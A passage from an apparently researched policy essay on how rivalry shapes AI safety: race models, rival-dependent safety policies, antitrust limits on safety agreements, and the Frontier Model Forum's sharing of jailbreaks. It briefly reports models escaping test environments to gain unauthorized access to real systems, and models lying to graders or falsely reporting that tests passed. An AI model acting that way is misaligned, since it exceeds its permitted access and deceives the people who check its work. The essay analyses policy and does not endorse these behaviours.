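In this formula, *e* is the mathematical constant, not enmity, and *m* measures how decisive a lead is. At *m* = 0, each competitor has a 50% chance of winning, and as *m* grows, the model approaches Armstrong and colleagues' model. At *m* = 6, a lead of 0.1 gives a 65% chance of winning.

In the main simulation, public information was riskier than private information only when *m* was above about 6. Below that, discovering that a rival was far ahead or behind gave both sides less reason to race, and this benefit outweighed the danger of discovering that the rival was close. Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the harm of secrecy with the missile race of the 1950s. The United States built missiles quickly because it believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. In 1961, it learned that the Soviet Union had 4 missiles, while it had 40 itself.

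They also considered the case where the loser's safety matters as well as the winner's. Each side then gets less of the benefit from its own precautions, so both take fewer. This case fits frontier AI better than a race with one winner, because several companies release powerful models at about the same time.

Armstrong and colleagues also assumed that each team chooses its safety level once. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, instead let two firms adjust their speed continuously while safety research advances at a fixed pace. A disaster becomes possible when the more advanced firm gets ahead of what safety research can handle, and it permanently ends both firms' profits. Keeping to the pace of safety research leaves both firms at least as well off as racing if

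$$\lambda \geq (1-g)(\alpha-\beta)$$

where λ is the effective disaster risk per year from racing, *g* is the speed of safety research as a share of the maximum speed of development, and α − β is the rate at which both firms' profits grow if they race together. Suppose profits would grow by 10% a year and safety research advances at half the maximum speed. The risk would then have to reach 5% a year before pacing paid off. Below this, the firms would prefer to race even if they trusted each other completely, because they count only their own lost profits and not the harm to everyone else.

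At intermediate levels of risk, both racing and pacing can be equilibria, so each firm's choice depends on what it expects the other to do. Secrecy is harmful here because a firm that stops pacing can build a larger lead before its rival responds if it can hide new capabilities until release. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, teams use information about a rival only to decide how much risk to take, but firms that can respond over time can also use it to deter cheating.

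In the experiment reported in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants responded to what their opponent had just done, and those who were behind chose unsafe development more often. By contrast, *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a theoretical study of rival states, finds that if the rivals are only moderately hostile, a laggard won't use a risky technology until it catches up with the leader. The experiment was a simplified game, and company boards may behave differently from its participants.

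The AI race of 2026 doesn't look very decisive, because several developers sell competing models and a lead of a few months hasn't driven the others out. So publishing capability measures, as OpenAI and Anthropic have begun to do, probably lowers the risk more than it raises it. That could change if AI automates most AI research and a small lead starts to grow by itself.

### Capability information and safety findings

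*Racing to the Precipice* warns about companies knowing each other's capabilities. A company that learns how close its rival is may change how much risk it takes, but one that learns how to prevent a fault can be safer without slowing down as much.

Suppose both teams in the race model learn a method that halves the speed they lose for any given level of safety. Each team's score becomes its capability minus *s*/2. Doubling both scores, to twice capability minus *s*, doesn't change their order, so this is the original race with µ doubled. In the table above, that cuts the risk from 50% to 15% when each team knows only its own capability, and from 52% to 30% when both capabilities are public. The teams use some of the improvement to go faster, but the risk still falls in every case.

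Some information matters for both safety and competition. A test result showing that a model can plan a cyberattack is a warning, but competitors can also learn from it how capable the model is. The developer could share the test and the relevant safeguards while giving only a range for the score. A method that improves both safety and performance is harder to share without helping competitors, so the developer may want something in return. *The IAEA Solution* examines such a bargain between states, in which the lagging state agrees not to pursue a dangerous technology and the leading state shares other technical discoveries in return. In its model, both sides sometimes keep to the bargain without outside enforcement.

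### Five conditions for cooperation

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* identifies five factors that make companies more likely to cooperate on safety. They are high trust that others will cooperate, large shared gains if everyone does (shared upside), small losses for a company that cooperates alone (low exposure), small gains for one that exploits the others (low advantage), and large shared losses if nobody cooperates (shared downside). If *q* is the probability that a rival cooperates, a company should cooperate when

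$$qa + (1-q)b > qc + (1-q)d$$

where *a* is its payoff if both cooperate, *b* if it cooperates alone, *c* if only the rival cooperates and *d* if neither does.

In a single exchange with the earlier figures, these payoffs are $30 million, −$20 million, $50 million and zero. A company is $20 million better off staying silent whatever its rival does, so even complete trust would not be enough to make sharing worthwhile. Trust matters when something else, such as repeated dealing, makes it worthwhile to cooperate with a company that will cooperate in return.

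In 2026, AI companies seem to have much to gain from sharing what they learn about safety, because they keep running into the same problems and one company's solution is likely to be useful to the rest. OpenAI and Anthropic both accidentally let graders see their models' reasoning, so each could have learned from the other's mistake. According to *'Gambling with our lives'* (Huamani, 2026), the two companies also announced about a week apart that their models had escaped from test environments and gained unauthorized access to real computer systems.

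Roughly 40% of the stock market is tied to expectations about AI, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. A serious accident at one company could therefore also be expensive for all the others, but no developer would count the harm to people outside the industry.

Low exposure and low advantage are harder to find. When the leading companies are closely matched, each gains more by pressing ahead while the others hold back. More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies petitioned for an internationally coordinated slowdown, citing "intense competitive pressure" as a reason that no company could slow down alone. But a company risks little by sharing a jailbreak, and much more by delaying a model for six months. Conditions are therefore much better for cooperating on small steps than for agreeing to a common limit.

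Frontier AI developers trust one another only partly. The Frontier Model Forum's members have agreed to share information, and OpenAI and Anthropic have each published figures they used to keep private. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* recommends building openness gradually, because then no single step gives a company much to gain by cheating. Publishing the figures fits that advice, but it is weak evidence of whether either company would keep a promise that put it at a disadvantage and that the other couldn't check.

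Experience in other industries suggests that outside enforcement helps. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, through which American nuclear operators inspect one another's plants and share good practice, generally has a better reputation than Responsible Care, the chemical industry's programme. The paper suggests this may be because the nuclear regulator can monitor the institute's work and back it with meaningful sanctions.

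### Safety policies that depend on rivals

Developers' own safety policies provide some of the clearest evidence that rivalry affects their conduct. In its Preparedness Framework of April 2025, OpenAI reserved the right to relax its safeguards if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable protections. It may do so only if the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, OpenAI announces it publicly, and OpenAI's safeguards remain stronger than the other developer's. If every company followed this rule, each would stay slightly safer than the least careful one, but they could all end up with much weaker safeguards than they started with.

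Anthropic's policy has changed more. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that in the first version, from September 2023, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still publicly committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable, though a footnote allowed it to lower its requirements if a rival passed a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards.

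Anthropic dropped the pause pledge in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive as saying that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Some people dispute how firm such pledges were. In a LessWrong forum discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one commenter granted that they didn't explicitly require a company to pause alone, but thought it would be odd to assume an exception for when others carried on.

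The current wording, in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), makes three commitments that depend on competitors:

- If Anthropic has a highly capable model, or soon will, and clear evidence that no competitor is about to develop one, it will delay development and deployment as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained.
- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will match or exceed their overall level of protection, and delay until it can.
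- If one competitor adopts a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay.

The commitment to delay when far ahead resembles a result in *Racing to the Precipice*, in which the leader's safety level rises with the size of its lead when capabilities are public. None of the three commitments requires a delay in a close race against a competitor with weak safeguards, which the race models predict is the most dangerous case. All three also require evidence about competitors that may be secret, and Anthropic acknowledges that it will often lack the information to know whether they apply. A rival that wanted Anthropic to be more careful could therefore help by showing that its own safeguards were strong.

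Anthropic can still be more careful than its policy requires, and in April 2026 it clarified that it remained free to pause in any circumstances. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that on 30 November the company announced it had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up. When Anthropic updated its policy page two days later, version 3.4 was still the current policy, so the pause was a choice the company could reverse.

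### Investors and former staff

Anthropic and OpenAI have been preparing to sell shares to the public. By late October, Anthropic had filed its registration document with the US securities regulator (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*). A planned share sale makes a commercial lead more valuable because investors pay for expected growth. According to *Two Anthropics*, investor presentations projected that Anthropic's revenue would rise from $26 billion in 2026 to $70 billion in 2028, and a long delay could put such a forecast at risk.

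But a share sale also exposes the company to a fall in confidence after another developer's accident, which raises *H* as well as *L*. Anthropic paused releases after filing, so the prospect of public investors evidently didn't rule out a costly safety measure. It is also a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh a stated public benefit alongside shareholders' returns. This doesn't show how either company will behave after several quarters of disappointing results.

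Jacob Coxon, who spent three years doing research at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. According to Huamani, Coxon said that the two companies cared more about beating each other and their foreign competitors than about safety, and were "gambling with our lives". Two current Anthropic employees publicly agreed. The criticism is useful evidence because Coxon had worked at both companies. But it is a general judgment about their priorities, and Coxon didn't identify a particular precaution that either company had abandoned to save time in the public statement as reported. Anthropic had recently said that it was acting to "prioritize safety over speed when the two are in tension".

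### The race to the top

Anthropic's founders were more hopeful about competition. They expected a careful, commercially successful company to push its rivals to improve, which they called a "race to the top". Customers and talented researchers would prefer the safer company, and others would copy its practices to keep up. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) gives a related reason for taking part in the race: the size of the risk depends heavily on how developers train, test and restrain their models, so it matters who the developers are.

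After Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy, 11 other companies adopted similar frameworks, according to GovAI. Those frameworks provided a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. One company's voluntary policy may therefore have helped create legal duties for its competitors, including some that would never have copied it willingly.

*Two Anthropics* points out that the companies may have converged because they faced similar pressure from regulators, so the resemblance doesn't prove that Anthropic caused it. Governments did ask for such frameworks, and at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish them. Anthropic's policy could still have influenced what governments asked for, but that differs from customers rewarding the safest company. Companies can also copy one another's exceptions. By February 2026, both OpenAI and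 Anthropic had policies that made some safeguards depend on what rivals did.

Customers can reward only the safety they can see and care about. A bank will notice if a coding assistant deletes its files or falsely reports that tests passed, and may switch to a competitor. The bank has much less reason to pay for protection against a biological attack on strangers, and no easy way to compare how well two developers provide it. Competition is therefore likely to improve reliability more than it reduces catastrophic risk, unless regulators or insurers make developers pay for that risk.

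Even where customers reward safety, competition can discourage sharing. A developer that sells its models as the safest on the market loses part of that advantage when it teaches a rival how to match them, which raises *L*. The race to the top gives companies more reason to discover and advertise better safeguards than to explain how they work.

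## What antitrust law lets competitors agree about safety

A developer willing to bear the commercial cost of sharing must still consider whether antitrust law allows it. Most safety coordination requires competitors to agree on something, and antitrust law exists to stop competitors from agreeing not to compete. Most exchanges of safety findings would probably survive a challenge in an American court. An agreement to stop training at a common limit might not, and a court could rule it illegal without considering whether it improved safety.

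### The American rule

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, passed in 1890, prohibits every "contract, combination ... or conspiracy, in restraint of trade". A violation requires an agreement, so a company that decides by itself to delay a model does not break section 1. Nicholas Felstead, a fellow at the Center for Law & AI Risk, points out in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that companies that merely watch each other and behave alike do not break it either. But an informal understanding between two competitors counts as an agreement, even if neither writes it down.

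Courts usually treat agreements to fix prices, divide a market or limit output as illegal *per se*, which means the companies can't defend them by showing that they meant well or that the agreement did some good. Courts judge most other agreements by the rule of reason, weighing the harm to competition against the benefits.

Some well-meant safety agreements could be illegal per se. Two developers would be fixing prices if they agreed on a minimum price for their safest models to fund more testing. They would be allocating markets if they agreed that one would serve businesses and the other consumers to avoid duplicating work.

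Even under the rule of reason, safety may not count as a benefit. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) discusses *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, a Supreme Court case about an engineers' association that had banned competitive bidding. The association argued that competing on price would lead to dangerous work. The Court called this defence "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". It reasoned that Congress had already decided that competition was good for the public, so the engineers could not argue otherwise for their own industry.

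A developer can still argue that safety is part of a product's quality and that cooperation gives customers a better product. This argument works reasonably well for reliability but poorly for protection against catastrophic risks, because customers have little reason to pay for that protection.

### When exchanging information becomes evidence of collusion

Competitors who exchange information can face legal trouble if the exchange itself weakens competition, which courts generally judge by the rule of reason. The exchange can also help a plaintiff prove a hidden agreement. If two companies tell each other their planned prices and both then raise them, a court may infer that they agreed to do so.

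The most sensitive information concerns future prices, product strategy and particular customers. Suppose a developer warns a rival that its next model, due in March, is unusually good at finding software flaws. The warning helps the rival prepare for similar abilities in its own model. The developer can easily leave out the release date, which doesn't improve safety but lets the rival judge how long it can wait before releasing a competing product.

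Testing a competitor's unreleased model is more difficult because the tester can see how capable it is and may guess when it will be released. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, suggests that OpenAI and Anthropic may have tested only each other's public models in a 2025 joint exercise because they feared regulatory scrutiny. Commercial secrecy would explain this choice equally well.

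### The European rule

European Union law takes a similar approach but has an explicit exemption. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements that have the object or effect of restricting competition. An agreement escapes the prohibition if it meets four conditions:

- It improves production or distribution, or promotes technical or economic progress.
- Consumers receive a fair share of the benefit.
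- Every restriction is indispensable to achieving that benefit.
- The companies do not eliminate competition for a substantial part of the products concerned.

In principle, even an agreement to limit output can qualify, so a European court would consider a defendant's justification where an American court might not. But the conditions are hard to meet. A group containing every frontier developer would struggle to meet the last condition, and companies agreeing to a pause would also have to show that no less restrictive measure would work.

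A 2023 regulation automatically exempts some joint research and development. For competitors, it applies only if their combined market share is no more than 25%, and it doesn't cover agreements to limit output. A joint research project between two smaller developers might qualify. One between the leading companies probably would not, though this depends on how a regulator defines the market.

An American exemption would not protect a company from European enforcement, so developers that sell in both places need an arrangement that is lawful in both.

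### Swapping jailbreaks

Suppose Anthropic finds a jailbreak that works on several companies' models and sends it to OpenAI. Neither company learns anything about the other's prices or plans or gives up the right to sell anything, and both companies' customers get a safer product. A plaintiff would have trouble finding any harm to competition, and members of the Frontier Model Forum already exchange this kind of information.

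Congress has exempted a very similar practice from antitrust law. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 lets companies exchange signs of cyber threats, or defences against them, for cybersecurity purposes. Felstead sees some merit in the argument that the Act's wording could already cover exchanges between AI developers, but would still prefer an express exemption. The Act concerns threats to information systems, so it probably fits a jailbreak that makes a model write malicious software better than one that extracts instructions for a biological weapon.

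Even if the exchange itself is lawful, the companies could still break antitrust law by agreeing not to compete on safety, for example by promising not to advertise that their models resisted the jailbreak.

### Agreeing on a minimum test before release

Suppose the leading developers agree to test every new model for its ability to help make biological weapons. If they agree only on the test questions, how to elicit the model's capabilities and how to report the results, the agreement resembles ordinary standard-setting, and a court would probably apply the rule of reason. The agreement also has a benefit that counts under antitrust law, since customers can compare models on a quality they would otherwise have to take on trust.

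The agreement becomes riskier if it bars companies from releasing a model that fails the test, because they are then deciding together which products reach the market and when. They could choose a test so expensive that a small rival can't afford it, or one that no open-weight model can pass. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, put questions to unnamed antitrust experts for *AI & Antitrust* (2026), and one warned of industries' "long history" of setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety.

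In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head*, for example, makers of steel conduit, the pipe that protects electrical wires, recruited new members to a fire-safety association to vote against allowing plastic conduit. There were genuine questions about how plastic behaved in a fire, but the steel companies also had a commercial reason to raise them. The Supreme Court held in 1988 that their efforts to influence the association's safety code were not immune from antitrust law.

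A minimum standard can also become a maximum if competitors agree not to exceed it. In 2021, the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for colluding with Daimler over systems that clean diesel exhaust. The carmakers' technical meetings were not unlawful in themselves, but the companies also agreed not to compete by cleaning exhaust better than the law required. AI developers could do the same by agreeing that passing the common test was enough and that none of them would promise customers more.

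Developers can reduce these risks by letting an independent body choose the test, publishing the criteria and allowing any company to take it. They can also let each company decide what to do if its model fails, which removes much of the legal risk but also much of the safety benefit, because a company under commercial pressure could release the model anyway.

### Agreeing not to train beyond a limit

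An agreement to stop training at a common limit is, in form, an agreement to restrict output. The Supreme Court has said that courts ordinarily condemn such agreements per se. How a pause would fare depends on what binds the companies. Felstead compares four versions of a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, in which a dangerous result in one company's model leads others to pause work on similar ones:

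- **Each company decides for itself**, perhaps under public pressure. This raises little antitrust concern because there is no agreement.
- **The companies sign a contract with one another.** This carries a considerable risk of per se condemnation.
- **Each company signs a separate contract with the same auditor**, which runs the tests and tells everyone when to pause. This is easier to defend, but one company's failed test still stops another company's work.
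- **A law requires the pause.** Companies that obey it don't violate antitrust law.

The auditor version has the advantage that the companies do not control the decision. But each company would presumably sign only if it expected the others to sign too, so a plaintiff could describe the arrangement as a single agreement among the companies, made through the auditor.

The companies could argue that the per se rule should not apply. In *NCAA v. Board of Regents*, a case about college football broadcasts, the Supreme Court used the rule of reason because sports teams have to agree on rules before they can offer a game. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* notes that courts have also hesitated to apply the per se rule to unfamiliar types of agreement. A pause in AI development would be unfamiliar, so this second argument has some force. The comparison with football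 is weaker, since companies already sell frontier models without agreeing on any limit.

A court might also see AI as different because the possible harm is catastrophic and falls mostly on people who never bought the product. Felstead considers this possible but does not rely on it. The engineers in the 1978 case also said lives were at stake.

For a pause to work, companies need written terms, notifications, checks on one another and penalties for cheating. Otherwise they have little reason to believe that their rivals have stopped. But Felstead points out that these same features would help a plaintiff prove that the agreement exists and what its terms are. A vague promise carries less legal risk, but it is much less useful because it gives companies little assurance about what their rivals are doing.

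OpenAI's charter contains a unilateral promise that could easily become an agreement with a competitor. The company commits to "stop competing with and start assisting" a safety-conscious project that comes close to building artificial general intelligence before OpenAI does. OpenAI could lawfully stop competing on its own, but to assist the other project it would presumably need that project's consent. The two companies would then have an agreement under which one of them withdraws from the market.

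### The withdrawn guidelines

Companies once had official advice on such questions. In 2000, the US Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which share federal antitrust enforcement, published guidelines on collaboration among competitors. The guidelines explained how the agencies would analyse an agreement and described "safety zones" for collaborations they would not normally challenge.

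The agencies withdrew the guidelines in December 2024, saying the document relied on outdated policy statements and did not reflect how the law had developed. Andrew Ferguson, then an FTC commissioner and now its chairman, voted against the withdrawal. The withdrawal did not change the law, but it left lawyers with less to cite when telling a cautious company that a plan was probably lawful.

The old guidelines would have given the leading AI developers only limited assurance. Their general safety zone covered collaborations whose members together held no more than 20% of each affected market. A second zone, for research, required at least three other independent research efforts that could compete with the collaboration. Two developers working together might have met that condition, but an agreement among all of them could not have. Neither zone covered agreements that were illegal per se,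 so a contractual pause would still have been open to legal challenge.

By June 2026, the two agencies had opened a joint public inquiry into new guidance. According to Felstead, several submissions asked the agencies to protect safety collaboration among AI developers. Felstead wanted the agencies to go further and say when they would judge a pause by the rule of reason. The experts who answered the U.S. Chamber of Commerce in November were still asking for guidance, which suggests the inquiry had not yet settled the matter.

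### The subscribers' lawsuit

On 18 September 2026, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. Their case, *Buist v. Anthropic*, makes a single claim, under section 1. *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown* (Levine, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs want three times their damages and an order ending the alleged agreement. They hope to represent paying subscribers across the country.

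These plaintiffs say that the companies made their deal in public, whereas price-fixing cases usually involve secret meetings. On 12 September, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay calling for industry-wide coordination to slow the improvement of AI models. The plaintiffs treat the essay as an offer and the replies of three other executives as acceptance. Elon Musk of SpaceXAI wrote "Dario is right". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed on the need to pace development and committed OpenAI to the first step of the plan. Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind, called the essay the right path forward.

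The plaintiffs also cite a working group that they say had been meeting since July, and a statement by OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, that OpenAI had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, notes that the complaint contains no internal documents or confidential witnesses, and that the plaintiffs do not allege that the safety concerns are fake. They would not need to allege this if the court applied the per se rule.

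The evidence is stronger against some companies than others. Musk's three words express an opinion and do not commit SpaceXAI to anything. Altman's reply included a commitment, and Lehane's statement suggests that talks were already under way, though talks about safety need not include an agreement to slow down. To win, the plaintiffs have to show that the companies reached an understanding to limit their own progress, and public enthusiasm for an essay is not enough to show that.

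The alleged harm is also unusual. The plaintiffs argue that subscribers pay for future improvements as well as for today's model, so paying the same price for slower improvement is an overcharge. They do not allege that subscription prices rose. The argument makes sense in principle, since lower quality can hurt a customer as much as a higher price. The harm is hard to measure, though, because nobody can observe how good the models would have become without the alleged agreement. The plaintiffs concede that the effect on products had not yet appeared when they sued.

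The plaintiffs object to rivals limiting progress by private agreement. They do not object to the companies asking Congress, the White House or a federal agency for regulation, or even for an antitrust exemption, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). Section 1 also does not prevent a company from slowing down on its own, so Anthropic's decision in November to pause the general release of new advanced models would be lawful under that section if Anthropic made it alone. But the plaintiffs could try to present the pause as Anthropic carrying out its part of the agreement, so the company would do well to keep a record of its own reasons.

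By early October, the plaintiffs had served all four companies. The companies' responses were due on 14 and 15 October, and the court scheduled the first case conference for 23 December. The court had not yet certified a class or tested any of the claims.

### A barrier or an excuse?

Amodei anticipated the legal problem and suggested in the essay that the government could mediate talks between developers or at least "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman welcomed the idea of federal safety requirements but replied that "we do not believe we need to wait for an anti-trust exemption" to begin.

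Amodei and Altman may both be right, because they could have different activities in mind. OpenAI can publish its own measurements, invite outside testers and exchange jailbreaks without an exemption, but a binding agreement on how fast to improve models may need one. The plaintiffs nevertheless use both statements against the companies, arguing that Amodei's request shows awareness of the legal risk and that Altman's reply shows willingness to go ahead regardless. If courts accept this reasoning, companies will have a good reason not to ask the government for permission.

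In-house lawyers have reasons to be cautious even if they expect to win. A private plaintiff can sue whatever the federal agencies think, state attorneys general can bring their own cases, and a successful plaintiff receives triple damages. Suppose that 20 million subscribers each pay $240 a year and a court finds that an agreement made their subscriptions worth 5% less. These figures are invented, but they show how a small loss per customer grows:

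$$20{,}000{,}000 \times \$240 \times 0.05 \times 3 = \$720\text{ million}$$

Legal risk adds another cost to the decision about whether to share a finding. A developer that cares only about profit now shares if

$$p \times H > L + r \times D$$

As before, sharing is worth *p* × *H* to the developer and costs it a commercial lead worth *L*. Sharing also raises the probability of losing an antitrust case by *r*, and losing would cost *D*. If *r* is 1% and *D* is $720 million, the legal risk costs the developer $7.2 million on average. If sharing gives away no commercial lead, the developer still gains by sharing a finding worth $40 million to it, but loses by sharing one worth $4 million.

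For a jailbreak or a description of a model lying to its grader, *r* should be far below 1%. A developer that cites antitrust law as its reason for withholding such a finding is therefore either badly advised or withholding it for another reason. An agreement to limit training does carry a real antitrust risk. Subscribers sued within a week of Amodei's essay, before anyone had announced a binding limit.

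Anthropic asked regulators in 2024 for guidance on which forms of safety coordination the law permits, well before the current debate over a slowdown. This timing also counts against the view that the companies invented their concern about antitrust law as an excuse. But an exemption could be very profitable for the leading companies. If they could lawfully agree to slow down, they could spend less on competing with one another and keep charging the same prices.

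FTC chairman Ferguson has said publicly that, in his personal view, "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of AI companies that seek exemptions while lobbying for new regulations (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). The Trump administration has dismissed the request as "moat-digging", meaning an attempt to keep competitors out, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Law360 describes the companies' proposed exemption as broad, whereas Amodei's essay asked for a narrow one. Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

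Miller, a practising lawyer, takes a middle position in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, arguing that existing law allows more joint safety work than the dispute over a waiver suggests. A company could show that its concern is sincere by pursuing the work that the law already allows. It could describe a specific plan to the Justice Department and ask whether the department would object.

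### What each remedy would protect

The proposed remedies differ mainly in whom they bind. Federal agencies use guidance to tell companies how the agencies intend to act. The Justice Department can issue a business review letter saying how it intends to act on a specific plan a company has submitted, and the FTC can issue similar advisory opinions. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act (NCRPA) changes how courts treat joint research. A statutory safe harbour would make specified cooperation lawful regardless of who sued.

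| Remedy | What it protects | What remains exposed | How it could shelter a cartel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency guidance | Any cooperation the agencies describe as acceptable | Private and state lawsuits, or a change of policy by the next administration | Companies could stretch a vague term such as "good-faith safety work" to cover talks about release dates |
| Business review letter | One plan, as the companies described it | Private and state lawsuits, and anything outside the plan | Companies could use approved meetings to discuss matters they left out of the request |
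| NCRPA | Joint research, testing and exchange of research information under a contract | Agreements that restrict sales or divide a market | Companies could replace competing research with one joint project and all advance at its speed |
| Statutory safe harbour | Whatever cooperation Congress lists | Conduct outside the list, and enforcement abroad | Companies could label commercial information as a safety risk |

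Guidance is the quickest remedy and the easiest to correct. Most of the experts who answered the U.S. Chamber of Commerce opposed a formal exemption, but many thought guidance or a review letter would help. One argued that technology might soon make rules written by Congress obsolete, whereas agencies can amend or withdraw guidance. That flexibility is a drawback for a company planning several years of joint work, as the events of December 2024 show. Guidance also could not have prevented the subscribers' lawsuit, though it might have given the companies something to cite in their defence.

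A review letter is more precise and harder to abuse, because the companies have to explain their plan in advance. But the process can take months, and a developer that has just discovered a dangerous jailbreak can't wait that long. Review letters therefore suit standing arrangements, such as a joint testing programme, better than urgent warnings.

The NCRPA already covers a good deal of safety work. Courts must judge qualifying joint ventures under the rule of reason, including under similar state laws. Companies that notify the agencies can limit any damages to the actual loss rather than triple that amount, and they may recover their legal fees if they win. Joint work on methods for attacking their own models, or on benchmarks for comparing them, would probably qualify. The Act also protects organisations that develop standards, but not the companies taking part in them, so Google, OpenAI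 and Anthropic would still need to be careful in the standards body they are planning.

The Act does not cover agreements that restrict the marketing or distribution of a participant's product, which matters for the second and third test cases. A joint test could be covered, but a promise not to release a model that failed it would not be. Felstead proposes amending the Act to permit pauses that respond to specific dangers, if the process is transparent, temporary and open to review.

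That amendment might not be enough. It would move pauses from the per se rule to the rule of reason, but the Act requires courts to consider factors "affecting competition", and a judge who followed *Professional Engineers* could still refuse to count fewer deaths as a benefit. Congress would have to state explicitly that safety counts as a benefit, and would probably have to specify who decides whether a danger is serious enough.

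The Law Reform Institute has drafted an antitrust exemption modelled on the 2015 cybersecurity law. It would protect companies that share information or assistance to prevent, investigate or reduce a "frontier model risk". The government could still seek an injunction against anticompetitive conduct, which limits the danger of abuse, but it might not learn of private exchanges until they had done harm. The draft covers warnings and help between companies but does not clearly cover an agreement to stop training, so it would give the most certainty to the kind of cooperation that is already least likely to be illegal.

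Gold (2026) reports in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators had secured a narrow antitrust exemption for AI companies in the annual defence bill earlier in 2026. No exemption had become law by the time the subscribers sued in September.

Felstead thinks the cleanest way to arrange a pause would be a statute requiring developers to stop when their models reach specified capabilities. Companies that obeyed it would not be conspiring, and regulators could impose the same limit on a rival that would not have agreed to it. The leading developers could still lobby together for a threshold that suited them and hurt smaller competitors. The Sherman Act generally would not stop them, because American courts protect companies' right to petition the government jointly, even when their aim is to reduce competition.

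## Exchanging threats, vulnerabilities and incidents among rivals

Telling a competitor about a jailbreak does a developer little harm and carries little antitrust risk, so companies have few good reasons to keep one secret. Six developers have had a formal channel for such warnings since March 2025. They say it has made their models safer, but they haven't said how often they use it. The channel is better suited to reporting attacks by outsiders than the developers' own mistakes.

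### How the Frontier Model Forum's exchange works

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Forum in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined later. The Forum spent about a year working out with the companies' experts and lawyers what the companies could exchange. Meanwhile, it tried out briefings on work its members were publishing. For example, when Anthropic published several jailbreaks, the Forum alerted researchers at the other companies.

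According to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, the 2025 agreement covers three categories:

- **Vulnerabilities** are flaws that compromise a model's safety, security or intended function. Examples include jailbreaks and poisoned training data.
- **Threats** are attempts to gain unauthorized access to a model or manipulate it. Members can share who the attackers may be, how they work and what technical traces they leave.
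- **Capabilities of concern** are abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping to make biological weapons, carrying out cyberattacks or acting autonomously.

Only members receive the information, and they may use it for nine purposes, all tied to safety or security. A company can turn a rival's jailbreaks into training examples that teach its own model to refuse, or use them to test its safeguards. It can't use a rival's test results to plan a product. But the companies would struggle to enforce this limit on what their employees remember. An engineer who learns how a rival brought out an unexpected ability in a safety test might later use the same technique to improve a product without meaning to.

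In February 2026, the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* reported that members had exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. They had also used their information-sharing agreement to develop guidance and test data for "dual-use" prompts, questions that a legitimate researcher or an attacker might ask. In May, the Forum said that the exchange had led to concrete improvements at member companies.

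These are the Forum's own claims, and it gave no counts or worked examples. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, asked the Forum to publish how much members use the channel. That seems reasonable, since the number of items in each category and the usual delay between finding and sharing a flaw would reveal almost nothing to an attacker.

SpaceX's AI business and Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Z.ai are outside the Forum. A jailbreak that works on several members' models may well work on theirs too. The Forum planned to try sharing with other frontier developers, but it still had six members in June 2026. A central exchange should make expansion easier, because without one each pair of companies would need its own agreement. Six companies would need 15 agreements, and twelve would need 66.

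The agreement is also voluntary, and some kinds of safety finding don't fit it well. One example is the developer whose new grader taught its model to lie about running tests. The problem could count as a weakness that compromises the model's intended function, but the Forum's examples of weaknesses all involve someone attacking a model or its data. None of the three categories mentions training mistakes or near misses. A member could still share the finding, but its lawyers might reasonably ask whether the agreement's protections applied.

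### Sharing, reporting and responding

In its May 2026 brief, the Frontier Model Forum argues that a system designed for information sharing, incident reporting or incident response will do the other two badly, although people often treat all three as the same thing.

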